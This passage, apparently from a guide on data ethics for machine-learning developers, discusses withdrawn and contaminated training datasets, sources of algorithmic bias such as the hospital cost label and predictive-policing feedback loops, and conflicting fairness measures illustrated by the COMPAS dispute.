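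Cleaning the dataset did not change the models developers had already trained on it. In ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, praised LAION's work but called for withdrawing "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images. Runway left an old version of Stable Diffusion easily accessible until the week LAION re-released the dataset. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to missing records, since no software connected the dataset to the models derived from it.

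Datasets can keep appearing in research after their makers withdraw them. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited three datasets of faces and people. The makers of two of these datasets, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, took them offline in April 2019 after critics objected to how they had gathered the data and how others were using it. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M held about ten million photographs of some 100,000 people, and DukeMTMC held video for following people from one camera to the next. In a one-in-five sample of papers, MS-Celeb-1M and its derivatives still appeared 54 times in work published in 2020, and DukeMTMC and its derivatives 73 times.

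Other people had cropped, cleaned and relabelled the data in MS-Celeb-1M, and some had published models trained on them. Of 21 online repositories with such models, only three kept the original restriction to non-commercial research. One person in an online discussion said that nearly everyone assumes such licences do not apply to trained models, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed the dataset because the research challenge was over, which gave users no reason to stop using it.

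Later evidence is mixed. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four projects still using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, although a search by dataset name would miss renamed copies. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) notes that most prominent face datasets are no longer available from their original sources but that people frequently redistribute them. Neves (2026) trained face-recognition models on MS1MV3, a cleaned derivative of MS-Celeb-1M, for *Different Defects, Different Effects*. *FunFace* (2026) acknowledges the withdrawal but still reports results on derived data to allow a fair comparison with earlier work. That aim is reasonable for a single study, but each study that publishes such results gives later researchers the same reason to keep using the data.

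### What the downloader owes

Peng and colleagues distinguish blame from responsibility. A developer may not be to blame for a passport in someone else's dataset but may still be well placed to keep it from spreading. Suppose the city with the emergency loan fund wants a program that recognises damaged boilers in photographs, and its developer considers training it on CommonPool.

The developer should find out where the pictures came from, what the licence covers, and whether anyone has withdrawn the dataset or an earlier one it derives from. A copy on a file-sharing site may not mention a withdrawal, so the developer should also look for news of the parent dataset. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes that government agencies, industry bodies and public-interest groups publish lists of benchmarks to stop using, which would help when the makers no longer maintain them. *A Critical Field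 Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* advises users to watch for consent problems beyond those the makers described, because a new use can create new ones.

The developer can do much of the remaining work before downloading any images, because the captions are already in the table. Keeping only the rows that mention boilers might reduce billions of pictures to thousands. The table also records where CommonPool's tool detected faces, so the developer can skip those pictures instead of blurring them. The download program saves hidden data that cameras attach to photographs. This data sometimes includes the owner's name and exact coordinates, which a boiler program doesn't need.

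The developer can then look through a few hundred of the remaining pictures, or all of them, which may also improve the program. Neves found duplicates, badly cropped faces and invalid images in MS1MV3, and models trained after targeted corrections matched the original performance in fewer steps.

To honour withdrawals, a developer needs to record which version of the table went into which model, so that rows can be deleted when the makers remove them. Correcting the model itself is harder. The city could probably retrain a boiler program cheaply, but retraining a large image generator is expensive, and researchers have no settled way to remove one person's data from a finished model. Developers of large models therefore have more reason to check beforehand.

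A developer who finds a stranger's passport in the dataset should tell the dataset's makers and host, but nobody should publish the picture or enough of its caption for others to find it. LAION complained that it learned of the Stanford findings from the press a day before publication, although the researchers had known for weeks or months. LAION had a reputation to defend, but its request for early notice is reasonable. Developers should report suspected abuse images to a body such as the Internet Watch Foundation, and should not go looking for them.

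### "No one can inspect billions of images"

In *Is this pre or post the stanford report for CSAM?*, mattmdjaga asked whether LAION had screened one of its smaller datasets. A LAION representative replied that it could not filter every example "short of hiring people to review each image". *TransFIRA* (2025), which uses faces from the web, similarly calls consent "not feasible at this scale" and adds that researchers broadly use its dataset. Neither the scale of a dataset nor its wide use shows that using it is acceptable. The city's developer avoids the problem by taking fewer pictures.

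Inspecting only part of a dataset can also be useful. The CommonPool auditors confirmed 168 résumés by looking at fewer than 4,000 images. Sampling works poorly for rare and very serious material. A one-in-a-thousand sample of LAION-5B would have contained about two of the 2,236 suspect links on average, and about one time in nine it would have contained none. Hash lists work better for images that experts have already identified, and LAION used lists with about 16 million entries.

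The objection is strongest for general-purpose models, such as image generators, which improve as developers add data and whose purpose is hard to narrow. One alternative is Mozilla's Common Voice, for which volunteers record their own speech. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* describes another, a collection of openly licensed images that needed a new captioning method because few of the images came with captions. But a photographer's licence does not mean that the person photographed consented. A company may still decide that it needs billions of scraped pictures, but because it chose that size, it cannot use the size to excuse what the dataset contains.

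### Open datasets and outside audits

LAION defends open datasets by arguing that anyone can inspect them, and the audits support this. Hong and colleagues could examine CommonPool, and Thiel could examine LAION-5B, because the makers had published them, while many companies do not disclose what they train on. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, who are severe critics of scraped data, write in *Multimodal datasets* (2021) that closing a dataset after an audit is "often a step backwards", because it does little about the underlying problems. Criticism may also fall hardest on the makers who disclose the most. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their audit could encourage developers to disclose even less.

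This is a strong argument for letting researchers examine scraped data, but a weaker one for letting everyone train on them. A developer who builds a product without looking at the pictures contributes nothing to the scrutiny LAION has in mind. Dataset makers can also treat the two uses differently, and Peng and colleagues suggest that they decide requests for riskier datasets case by case. LAION now requires anyone who wants Re-LAION-5B to state an affiliation and agree to use it for research, although its licence again permits commercial use. If someone finds another problem, LAION should at least have a list of users to warn.

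## How does bias arise when the developer collects nothing?

A developer can protect everyone in a dataset and still build an algorithm that is unfair to the people it is used on. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, argue that programmers rarely intend such discrimination and that it emerges as people use the algorithm, which makes its source hard to find or to explain to a court.

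In written testimony to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 2015, Barocas and Selbst described how bias can enter a hiring algorithm. An employer has to define a "good" employee, and the algorithm then learns from records of past employees. Their ratings may reflect a manager's prejudice, and few of them may be women or older workers. The recorded details may be too coarse to identify able people with unusual backgrounds, and some of the most useful details may correlate closely with race or sex. An employer could also choose such details deliberately to hide discrimination, but Barocas and Selbst expect unintentional discrimination to be far more common.

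Suresh and Guttag classify biases by the stage at which they arise. Historical bias is their term for societal bias, which even accurate data reproduce. Representation bias comes from having too few examples of some people, and measurement bias comes from using features or labels that are poor proxies. Aggregation bias comes from applying one rule to groups that need different ones. Evaluation bias comes from testing on the wrong people or by the wrong measure, and deployment bias comes from using the finished algorithm in unsuitable ways.

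The classification is useful because the remedy depends on the cause. In one example, an engineer finds that a smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's. She adds pictures of women, and the detector improves. A colleague whose hiring program underrates women adds more women's records, but nothing changes, because the program is trained to predict ratings that people gave, and the ratings in the new records contain the same prejudice.

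Five sources of bias matter most to developers who start from existing data: poorly chosen labels, selective labels, feedback loops, unrepresentative samples, and proxies for protected traits such as race or sex. Each involves a choice by the developer.

### A hospital algorithm that predicted cost

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Because places are expensive, hospitals use algorithms to find the patients who need them most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They had data that outsiders rarely see, including the algorithm's inputs, label and scores, and the patients' later health. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital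 automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Black patients with scores at the 97th percentile had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients with the same score. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with equal scores.

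The algorithm did not use race. Its developers had chosen the next year's total medical cost as the label, and it predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, the next year's care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All of the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues considered other explanations, including transport, work and childcare, mistrust of medicine, and doctors' treatment of Black patients. They cite a trial in which Black patients, randomly assigned to doctors, took up more preventive care when the doctor was Black.

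Selecting patients by predicted cost can be unfair to sick people even when the predictions are accurate. Suppose each point on an illness scale leads to $10,000 of spending in one group and $7,000, or 30% less, in another. If a hospital admits everyone whose predicted cost reaches $70,000, people in the first group need seven points of illness to qualify and people in the second need ten, which is 43% more. In general, if equal illness leads to a fraction *g* less spending in the second group, its members must be 1/(1 − *g*) times as ill to qualify, which is 1/0.7, or about 1.43, in this example. Predicting cost more accurately would not help, because the hospital would only apply the unequal standard more precisely.

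The real figures roughly fit this rule. Care for Black patients cost an average of $8,442 a year, $1,801 (about 18%) less than care for equally ill White patients. The rule predicts that Black patients would need about 21% more illness to get the same score. In the hospital's data, they had 26% more at the 97th percentile.

To estimate how many places the bias affected, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

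### What a different label achieved

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new algorithms in the same way, changing only the label. For each, they examined the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
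| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three identified patients who were ill and expensive to treat, and a developer could have defended any of them. Yet the Black share nearly doubled from one label to another. Even the highest share was well below 46.5%, probably in part because the swapping exercise compared patients by their illnesses in the year to be predicted, which a working algorithm cannot know in advance.

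There were reasonable arguments for using cost. Insurers record it well, and the programme was partly meant to save money. An actuarial society had also judged ten of the most common algorithms of this kind by how well they predicted cost. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have passed conventional validity checks as a reliable measure of how much care patients use. Those checks would not test whether use is an acceptable substitute for need when some patients have worse access to care.

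Morse reported in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* that Optum, which sells the algorithm, called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems use many data besides cost to select patients. Doctors had the final say over most places, but this raised the share of Black patients only slightly. Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and selection by predicted chronic conditions 29.2%.

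The company repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues suggested a new label that combined health with cost, without changing the rest of the algorithm. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers hoped to include the improvement in a later version of the algorithm, and PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* reported that Optum was working with them. Milliman (2020), which also sells risk scores, tested its own models for the same kind of bias.

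Choosing a good label may not require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports that a tool called AEquity could identify the least biased of the same three labels using data from 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available. But developers can only use a label that someone has recorded, and a developer who receives only insurance bills can't count undiagnosed illnesses.

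The choice of features also matters more when the label is flawed. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examines this problem using the same case. Visits to specialists, for example, reflect both illness and easy access to specialists, so adding them as a feature may improve predictions of cost but worsen predictions of need.

### One income threshold in more than 300 papers

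A developer who downloads a benchmark usually gets a label with it. UCI Adult, drawn from a 1994 US Census Bureau survey, describes 48,842 people by age, sex, race, education and other facts. The label to predict is whether each person earns more than $50,000 a year. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) counted more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness that used the dataset, and two major fairness software packages include it as a standard example.

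In 1994 the median American income was $26,000. About 76% of all people, 88% of Black people and 89% of women earned less than $50,000. A program that predicted an income below $50,000 for every Black person would therefore be right 88% of the time. A standard model trained on the Adult dataset to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 is 85% accurate overall, 91.4% accurate for Black people and 92.7% for women. This is unusual, since many algorithms do worse for disadvantaged groups, and the higher accuracy probably comes mostly from the $50,000 threshold.

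The published data record only whether a person's income exceeds $50,000. To test other thresholds, Ding and colleagues matched the features one by one to more than 400 candidate variables in the original survey and recovered exact incomes. They then retrained models with thresholds from $6,000 to $70,000 and applied three common methods for giving men and women, or Black and White people, favourable predictions at equal rates. These methods reduced accuracy much more when the threshold was near $25,000 than when it was near $50,000. A developer who read only results from the original dataset could conclude that equalising the rates reduces accuracy less than it often does.

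Ding and colleagues released new datasets that cover every state and several other tasks, including employment and health insurance. They kept $50,000 as the standard income threshold so that researchers could compare results with the old dataset, but also offered other thresholds. When they trained a model in one state and tested it in another, accuracy and fairness could each improve or worsen.

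The old dataset is still in use. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* describes it, South German Credit and COMPAS (a set of records about criminal defendants) as the field's de facto benchmark. The thesis uses all three in its experiments despite their known problems, and adds the newer income data. Testing new methods on familiar data makes sense, but the city with the emergency loan fund would need results from its own files, with its own definition of default, before choosing a method.

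### When earlier decisions determine which outcomes exist

Even a well-chosen label may be missing for most people. The city knows whether someone repaid only if it lent to them. Suppose 100 people with low incomes and no steady job applied, and loan officers approved 20 whom they trusted after a conversation. Eighteen of the 20 repaid. The officers did not write down what was said, so the files suggest that 90% of such applicants repay. If the city had lent to all 100, perhaps 60 would have. A developer who trains on approved loans alone would greatly overestimate how many of the next 100 would repay, since the program cannot repeat the conversations.

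Many institutions produce selective labels, which record outcomes only for cases that someone has already selected. An employer sees job performance only for the people it hires. For some diseases, hospitals have data only on patients whom doctors considered ill enough to test further. Amsterdam's welfare model was trained on applications that investigators had already singled out.

Police record crime selectively, which makes heavily patrolled places look worse. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tried to measure this for drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without relying on police data, they applied a national health survey to a simulated population that matched the city's residents. They estimated that drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but drug arrests in 2010 clustered in two largely poor and non-White areas, which had about 200 times as many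 as the places outside them.

Lum and Isaac then fed the police records into an algorithm published by PredPol, an American company that sold crime forecasts to police departments. The algorithm used only the type, place and time of past crimes, and the company's founders described it as race-neutral. For each day of 2011, they recorded which parts of the city the algorithm would have marked for extra patrols. Black residents would have been subject to these patrols at about twice the rate of White residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups.

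The Oakland study was a simulation. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that analysed PredPol's forecasts, points out that the study did not use predictions made for actual police work. Lum also acknowledges in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), a summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, that the study assumes people commit drug crimes where they live. Some arrests may have been for selling drugs, which does not necessarily happen where people use them. These doubts affect the exact ratio more than the general finding, because differences in where people use or sell drugs are unlikely to explain a gap of 200 to one.

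### How a prediction can confirm itself

If police go where an algorithm sends them and add what they find to the records, the next prediction depends partly on the last one. Lum and Isaac simulated this by increasing recorded crime by 20% wherever the algorithm sent patrols. Over the year, the algorithm predicted that a growing share of the city's crime would occur in the places it had already picked.

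In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues worked out mathematically when these loops occur. In their simplest model, a police chief has one officer, two districts, and an urn containing red balls for district A and black balls for district B. Every morning the chief draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the chief adds another ball of the same colour.

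When both districts have the same crime rate, the balls settle at a proportion that depends on the starting mix and on luck, so the chief never learns that the rates are equal. If the chief starts with one ball of each colour, every final proportion is equally likely.

If the rates differ even slightly, the result is more extreme. Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Let *x* be A's share of the balls. On an average day the chief adds 0.10*x* balls for A and 0.11(1 − *x*) for B. Each district's balls grow in proportion to the number it already has, like two savings accounts with slightly different interest rates. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run B has nearly all the balls and so gets nearly all the officer's visits.

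Crimes that residents report make the loop weaker, because the chief adds balls for them wherever the officer went that day. If the chief gives reports half the weight, the paper's formula produces these long-run shares:

| Crime rates in A and B | Correct share of patrols for B | B's share, patrol discoveries only | B's share, half weight on reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 11% | 52% | 100% | 54% |
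| 10% and 20% | 67% | 100% | 73% |

The loop therefore does little damage when most records come from residents, when nearly all crime happens in one district, or when districts have similar crime rates and the algorithm gives residents' reports some weight. Ensign and colleagues note that police have little use for predictions if crime rates are similar. They also assume that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere. Lum and Isaac doubt this, since people who distrust the police may not call them.

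Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the data the algorithm receives, without changing the algorithm. If the officer goes to A on 90% of days, the chief should discard 90% of the crimes the officer finds there and 10% of those found in B. If the crime rates are equal, the two districts then contribute the same number of records. In simulations of PredPol's own algorithm with Oakland data, uncorrected forecasts swung widely and missed the correct ratio, while corrected forecasts varied around it. To use this method, a developer must know where the officers went and which crimes they discovered themselves, which a file listing only crimes does not show.

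The best evidence against a strong effect in practice comes from Los Angeles. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analysed an experiment in three police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Each day officers received a map of 20 small areas to patrol, chosen by either an algorithm or a police analyst. The choice between the two was random, and officers did not know which had produced the map. The proportions of Black, Latino and White people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests in the mapped areas were roughly twice as high on algorithm days, but recorded crime there was also higher.

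The algorithm in this trial used burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which victims usually report. Ensign and colleagues' model predicts a weaker loop under those conditions, so the trial and the simulations are compatible. Brantingham and Mohler, who had helped develop PredPol's algorithm, acknowledge that they had no data on stops and searches and could not tell whether arrests were already biased on both kinds of day. They say pessimism may be justified if police use arrests or discretionary offences instead. The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a slow loop, because the two kinds of day alternated in the same places and a gradual distortion of the records could have affected both.

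Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020 after years of local opposition. Santa Cruz banned predictive policing the same year, and Oakland did so in 2021, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*.

A lending program can have a feedback loop that is harder to notice. If the city's program approves someone who then defaults, the default enters the files and the next version can learn from it. But there is no record of repayment to show that a refusal was wrong, because no loan was made. A developer who retrains the program each year on its own approvals could therefore reduce wrongful approvals while wrongful refusals continue.

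### People the records leave out

Existing data may include too few people from some groups, or people from the wrong place or time. ImageNet is a collection of 1.2 million pictures that many developers have used to train image software. About 45% of the pictures came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. Suresh and Guttag cite a test in which software trained on ImageNet was worse at recognising a "bridegroom" in pictures from Pakistan or India than in those from North America and Western Europe. The same problem arises when a developer uses 30-year-old records from Boston to make predictions about Boston today.

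A program trained on a perfectly representative sample can still be less accurate for a minority. Suppose moving often predicts default for most of the city's borrowers, but seasonal workers move for their jobs and repay as reliably as anyone. If seasonal workers make up 5% of the files, a program that applies the general pattern might be right for 60% of them and 90% of other borrowers. A developer who looks only at the overall accuracy, 88.5%, would see nothing wrong. Collecting more files in the same proportions would not necessarily help. Ding and colleagues found that larger datasets did not reliably reduce the differences between groups in their census tasks.

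Barocas and Selbst describe a similar problem in hiring. If older employees excel at a job but have different qualifications from their more numerous younger colleagues, a program will tend to favor the younger group's qualifications. More detailed records could reveal the older applicants' strengths, but employers may not want to pay for those records when they can check a university's name for free.

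SCORE2, which European doctors use to estimate a person's ten-year risk of heart disease, divides Europe into four regions and adjusts its estimates to each region's average. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (2025) reviews Dutch studies in which SCORE2 performed worse for poorer people and people of non-Dutch origin. A regional average can be correct even when many people in the region differ from it. The studies recommend that doctors supplement the score with their own judgement for these patients. That seems sensible for a doctor considering one patient, but it would be harder for a loan officer who has hundreds of scores and doesn't know who is missing from the data.

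### Why deleting race or sex does not remove bias

When an algorithm might discriminate, an obvious response for developers is to delete the protected trait, such as race, from the data. Two people whose records are otherwise identical will then get the same score whatever their race, which many people regard as a basic requirement of fairness. The Markup reports that PredPol defended itself by arguing that an algorithm without race data could not violate civil rights as other systems might.

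Other features, however, can reveal the missing trait. Imai and Khanna's program estimates race from a surname and an address. Even without such revealing features, several weak clues can add up. Suppose that 20% of the city's applicants belong to a minority, and that five facts in the files are each twice as common among its members as among everyone else. If these facts are otherwise unrelated, an applicant with one of them has a 33% chance of belonging to the minority. Each fact doubles the odds, so for an applicant with all five, the odds rise from 1:4 to 8:1, or a probability of 89%. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, calls such clues "redundant encodings".

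The developer could remove the proxies too, but would have to decide what counts as one. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* gives postcode, income and earlier arrests as common examples of racial proxies, and calls the definition "far from obvious". Income affects whether someone can repay a loan, but in many countries it also differs by race. Evolv, which predicted which employees would leave their jobs, found that distance from home to work was one of the best predictors. It dropped the feature because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, while other companies kept it. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious way to decide how strong a correlation must be before a feature becomes worrying, or how useful the feature must be to justify keeping it.

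To make outcomes more equal, some developers use the protected trait in training but withhold it when the program scores people. This can create new unfairness. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2018) shows that when other features partly reveal the group, such methods discriminate between members of the same group. If the city wanted to approve more women without scoring applicants on their sex, its program might favour applicants who work part-time, which would help men who work part-time and could hurt women who work full-time.

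Deleting a sensitive attribute also does not correct a bad label. The hospital algorithm excluded race from the start. Black patients cost only about 3% more than White patients at the median score, and 4% more in the top 5%, so adding race while still predicting cost would have raised their scores only slightly. PredPol's algorithm could reproduce the pattern of drug arrests in Oakland without any information about who lived there.

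A trait can also be necessary for accurate prediction. Suresh and Guttag point out that the same disease can cause different symptoms in men and women, so a medical program that ignores sex might not work well for either. A developer who deletes the trait from every copy of the files also can no longer compare results between groups. Obermeyer and colleagues were able to discover that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same scores only because the hospital had kept a record of race, which the algorithm never used.

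## Which measure of fairness should a developer choose?

A developer who can compare an algorithm's results between groups still has to decide which results to compare. Suppose the city's loan program scores 1,000 applicants from each of two districts, Northgate and Riverside, and flags the likely defaulters. The base rate, the share of applicants who would default, is 50% in Northgate (500 people) and 20% in Riverside (200 people). In both districts the program flags 60% of the people who would default, and 75% of its flags are correct.

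| | Northgate | Riverside |
|---|---|---|
| Would default, flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Would default, not flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Would repay, flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Would repay, not flagged | 400 | 760 |

The program wrongly flags 100 of the 500 Northgate applicants who would repay (20%), but only 40 of the 800 such applicants in Riverside (5%). So although the program has seemed to work equally well for both districts so far, a reliable applicant from Northgate is four times as likely to lose a loan as one from Riverside.

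### Five common measures

In the formulas below, Pr(flag | repay, group) is the share of a group's reliable applicants whom the program flags, and the other probabilities use the same notation.

- Statistical parity requires Pr(flag | group) to be the same for every group. It expresses the concern that burdens should fall on groups equally, and it protects groups whose records are worse because of past injustice. The program flags 40% of Northgate and 16% of Riverside.
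- Equal false positive rates require the same Pr(flag | repay, group). The concern is that nobody should be more exposed to an undeserved penalty because of their group, and the measure protects people who would repay. The rates are 20% and 5%.
- Equal false negative rates require the same Pr(no flag | default, group). The concern is that the program should find people equally well in every group, which protects those who would gain from a flag, such as sick patients whom a hospital might overlook. Both rates are 40%.
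- Equal false discovery rates, also called predictive parity, require the same Pr(repay | flag, group). The concern is that a flag should be equally trustworthy for everyone, and the measure protects flagged people from decisions based on weaker evidence than others face. Both rates are 25%.
- Calibration requires Pr(default | score = *s*, group) = *s* for every score *s*, so that 30% of the people who score 30% default, whatever their group. The concern is that a score should mean the same for everyone, and the measure protects people whose scores would otherwise exaggerate their risk.

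Some institutions instead compare the false positive share, the percentage of all people in the group who are wrongly flagged. Here it is 10% in Northgate and 4% in Riverside.

### Why the measures conflict

The difference in false positive rates follows from the base rates. Let *p* be a group's base rate, FPR and FNR its false positive and false negative rates, and FDR its false discovery rate. Among *N* applicants, *pN* would default, and the program correctly flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are FDR/(1 − FDR) wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who would repay gives

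FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR)

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used an equivalent formula to show that the measures conflict. If two groups have the same FDR and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the program's flags are all correct or all wrong. The formula gives a false positive rate of 1 × 1/3 × 0.6 = 20% for Northgate and 1/4 × 1/3 × 0.6 = 5% for Riverside. The developer could raise Riverside's false positive rate to 20% while still catching 60% of its defaulters, but this would mean wrongly flagging 160 people there, and 57% of Riverside's flags would be wrong.

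Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem about scores. Unless the algorithm can predict perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, a score that is calibrated within each group cannot also have the same average in both groups for people who would repay and the same average in both groups for people who would default.

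Let *x* be the average score of people who would repay and *y* that of people who would default. If a score is calibrated, its average over a group equals the group's base rate *p*, so *p* = (1 − *p*)*x* + *py*, or *p*(1 − *y*) = (1 − *p*)*x*. If *y* is 1, *x* must be 0 and every prediction is perfect. Otherwise *p*/(1 − *p*) = *x*/(1 − *y*). Since *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, *p* must be the same too. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

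A developer can sometimes improve one measure without worsening the others, even though the theorem rules out meeting all the conditions together. Suppose the developer finds more informative records, and the program now flags 90% of defaulters in each district, with 90% of its flags correct. Northgate then has 50 wrong flags and Riverside 20, so their false positive rates fall to 10% and 2.5%. The gap between those rates halves, and the other two error rates also fall.

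*Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) points out that a calibrated score can also lead to decisions with equal error rates. Suppose 400 people in Northgate score 75% and 600 score 33%, while 280 in Riverside score 43% and 720 score 11%. If these scores are accurate and the city flags everyone above 40%, both districts have a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 40%. The false discovery rates still differ, at 25% in Northgate and 57% in Riverside.

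Both results also take the base rates as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops that assumption, because people may change their behaviour in response to an algorithm. If a city offered easier repayment terms in Northgate, it might narrow the actual gap in defaults, which no adjustment to the program could do.

### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known argument about these measures concerns COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. Courts in Broward County, Florida, used it when deciding whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

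The reporters worked from existing data too. As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, they obtained two years of scores from the county sheriff through a public records request. They then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. In a check of 400 cases, 3.75% contained errors. They treated a score of 5 or more as a flag and a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and found these rates:

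| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| False discovery rate | 37% | 41% |

Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that error rates were the wrong test. The program's flags were about equally reliable for both groups, and other researchers found that defendants with the same score were about equally likely to be arrested again, whatever their race. ProPublica answered that this might satisfy the judges who used the scores, but that it looked very different to defendants whom the program had wrongly classed as future criminals.

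Each side had described COMPAS correctly by its own measure. If COMPAS had had the same two error rates for white defendants as for Black defendants, missing 28% of reoffenders and being wrong in 37% of its flags, the white false positive rate would still have been only about 27% by Chouldechova's formula. Most of the gap in false positive rates therefore follows from the difference in base rates. When ProPublica's reporters counted only scores of 8 or more as flags, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged, so the disparity did not depend on the lower threshold that some critics had objected to.

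*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing error in the data that raised the two-year rate of new arrests from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates, but it made COMPAS's flags look more reliable than they were.

A more basic problem is that the label, like the Oakland drug data, records arrests instead of crimes. Bao, Zhou and colleagues point out in *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) that the resulting errors are related to race. Two defendants with the same score may be equally likely to be arrested again but not equally likely to commit a crime. This weakens both Northpointe's defence and ProPublica's figures, which count people as harmless if the police did not arrest them.

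Bao and colleagues also object to using the dataset as an all-purpose test of new fairness methods. One of them had repeatedly reviewed manuscripts that treated a high-risk score as the result a defendant would want, apparently because the dataset codes it as "positive". *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) acknowledges the criticisms but still reports COMPAS results, to allow comparison with an earlier method.

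### Choosing by harm and by purpose

A developer can choose a measure by considering what happens to the people the algorithm flags. If they are penalised, the worst error is to penalise someone who would have done nothing wrong, so false positive rates deserve the most attention. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives every flagged defendant a fixed extra penalty. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between groups is the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the penalty were 12 months, the COMPAS figures would imply that Black defendants in this group would receive about two and a half more months on average than white ones.

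If a flag brings help, as in the hospital programme for patients with complex illnesses, the worst error is to miss someone who needs it. If the city uses its program to refuse loans to flagged applicants, it should compare false positive rates, but if it uses the same program to offer them free debt advice along with the loan, false negative rates matter more.

The choice also depends on how people will use the score. A loan officer who reads "30%" as a probability needs a calibrated score. Otherwise, as Kleinberg and colleagues note, the officer has a reason to treat people with the same score differently according to their group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) reports that in Broward County, fewer than half of the women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. A judge who assumed that the same score meant the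 same risk would have been too harsh on women. Wisconsin avoids this by using separate risk scales for men and women.

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt proved in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* that ordinary training produces calibrated scores in many settings. A developer who never thinks about fairness measures is therefore likely to end up with calibration. The paper also shows that the closer a score gets to the best possible one, the more strongly it violates statistical parity and equal error rates.

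But a calibrated score can be very unfair. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare such scores to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods. Suppose half the applicants in a mostly minority district have a 10% risk of default and the other half 70%. A lender who looks only at postcodes would give them all a score of 40%. The score is calibrated, since 40% of them would default, but if the lender refuses anyone with a score above 25%, it would refuse everyone, including the people with a 10% risk.

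### Can equal error rates harm the people they are meant to protect?

Corbett-Davies and Goel think developers should usually estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone. They consider this closer to the ordinary legal and economic idea of equal treatment, because two people with the same risk get the same decision. Error rates will generally differ between groups under this policy, but Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that equalizing them can make both groups worse off.

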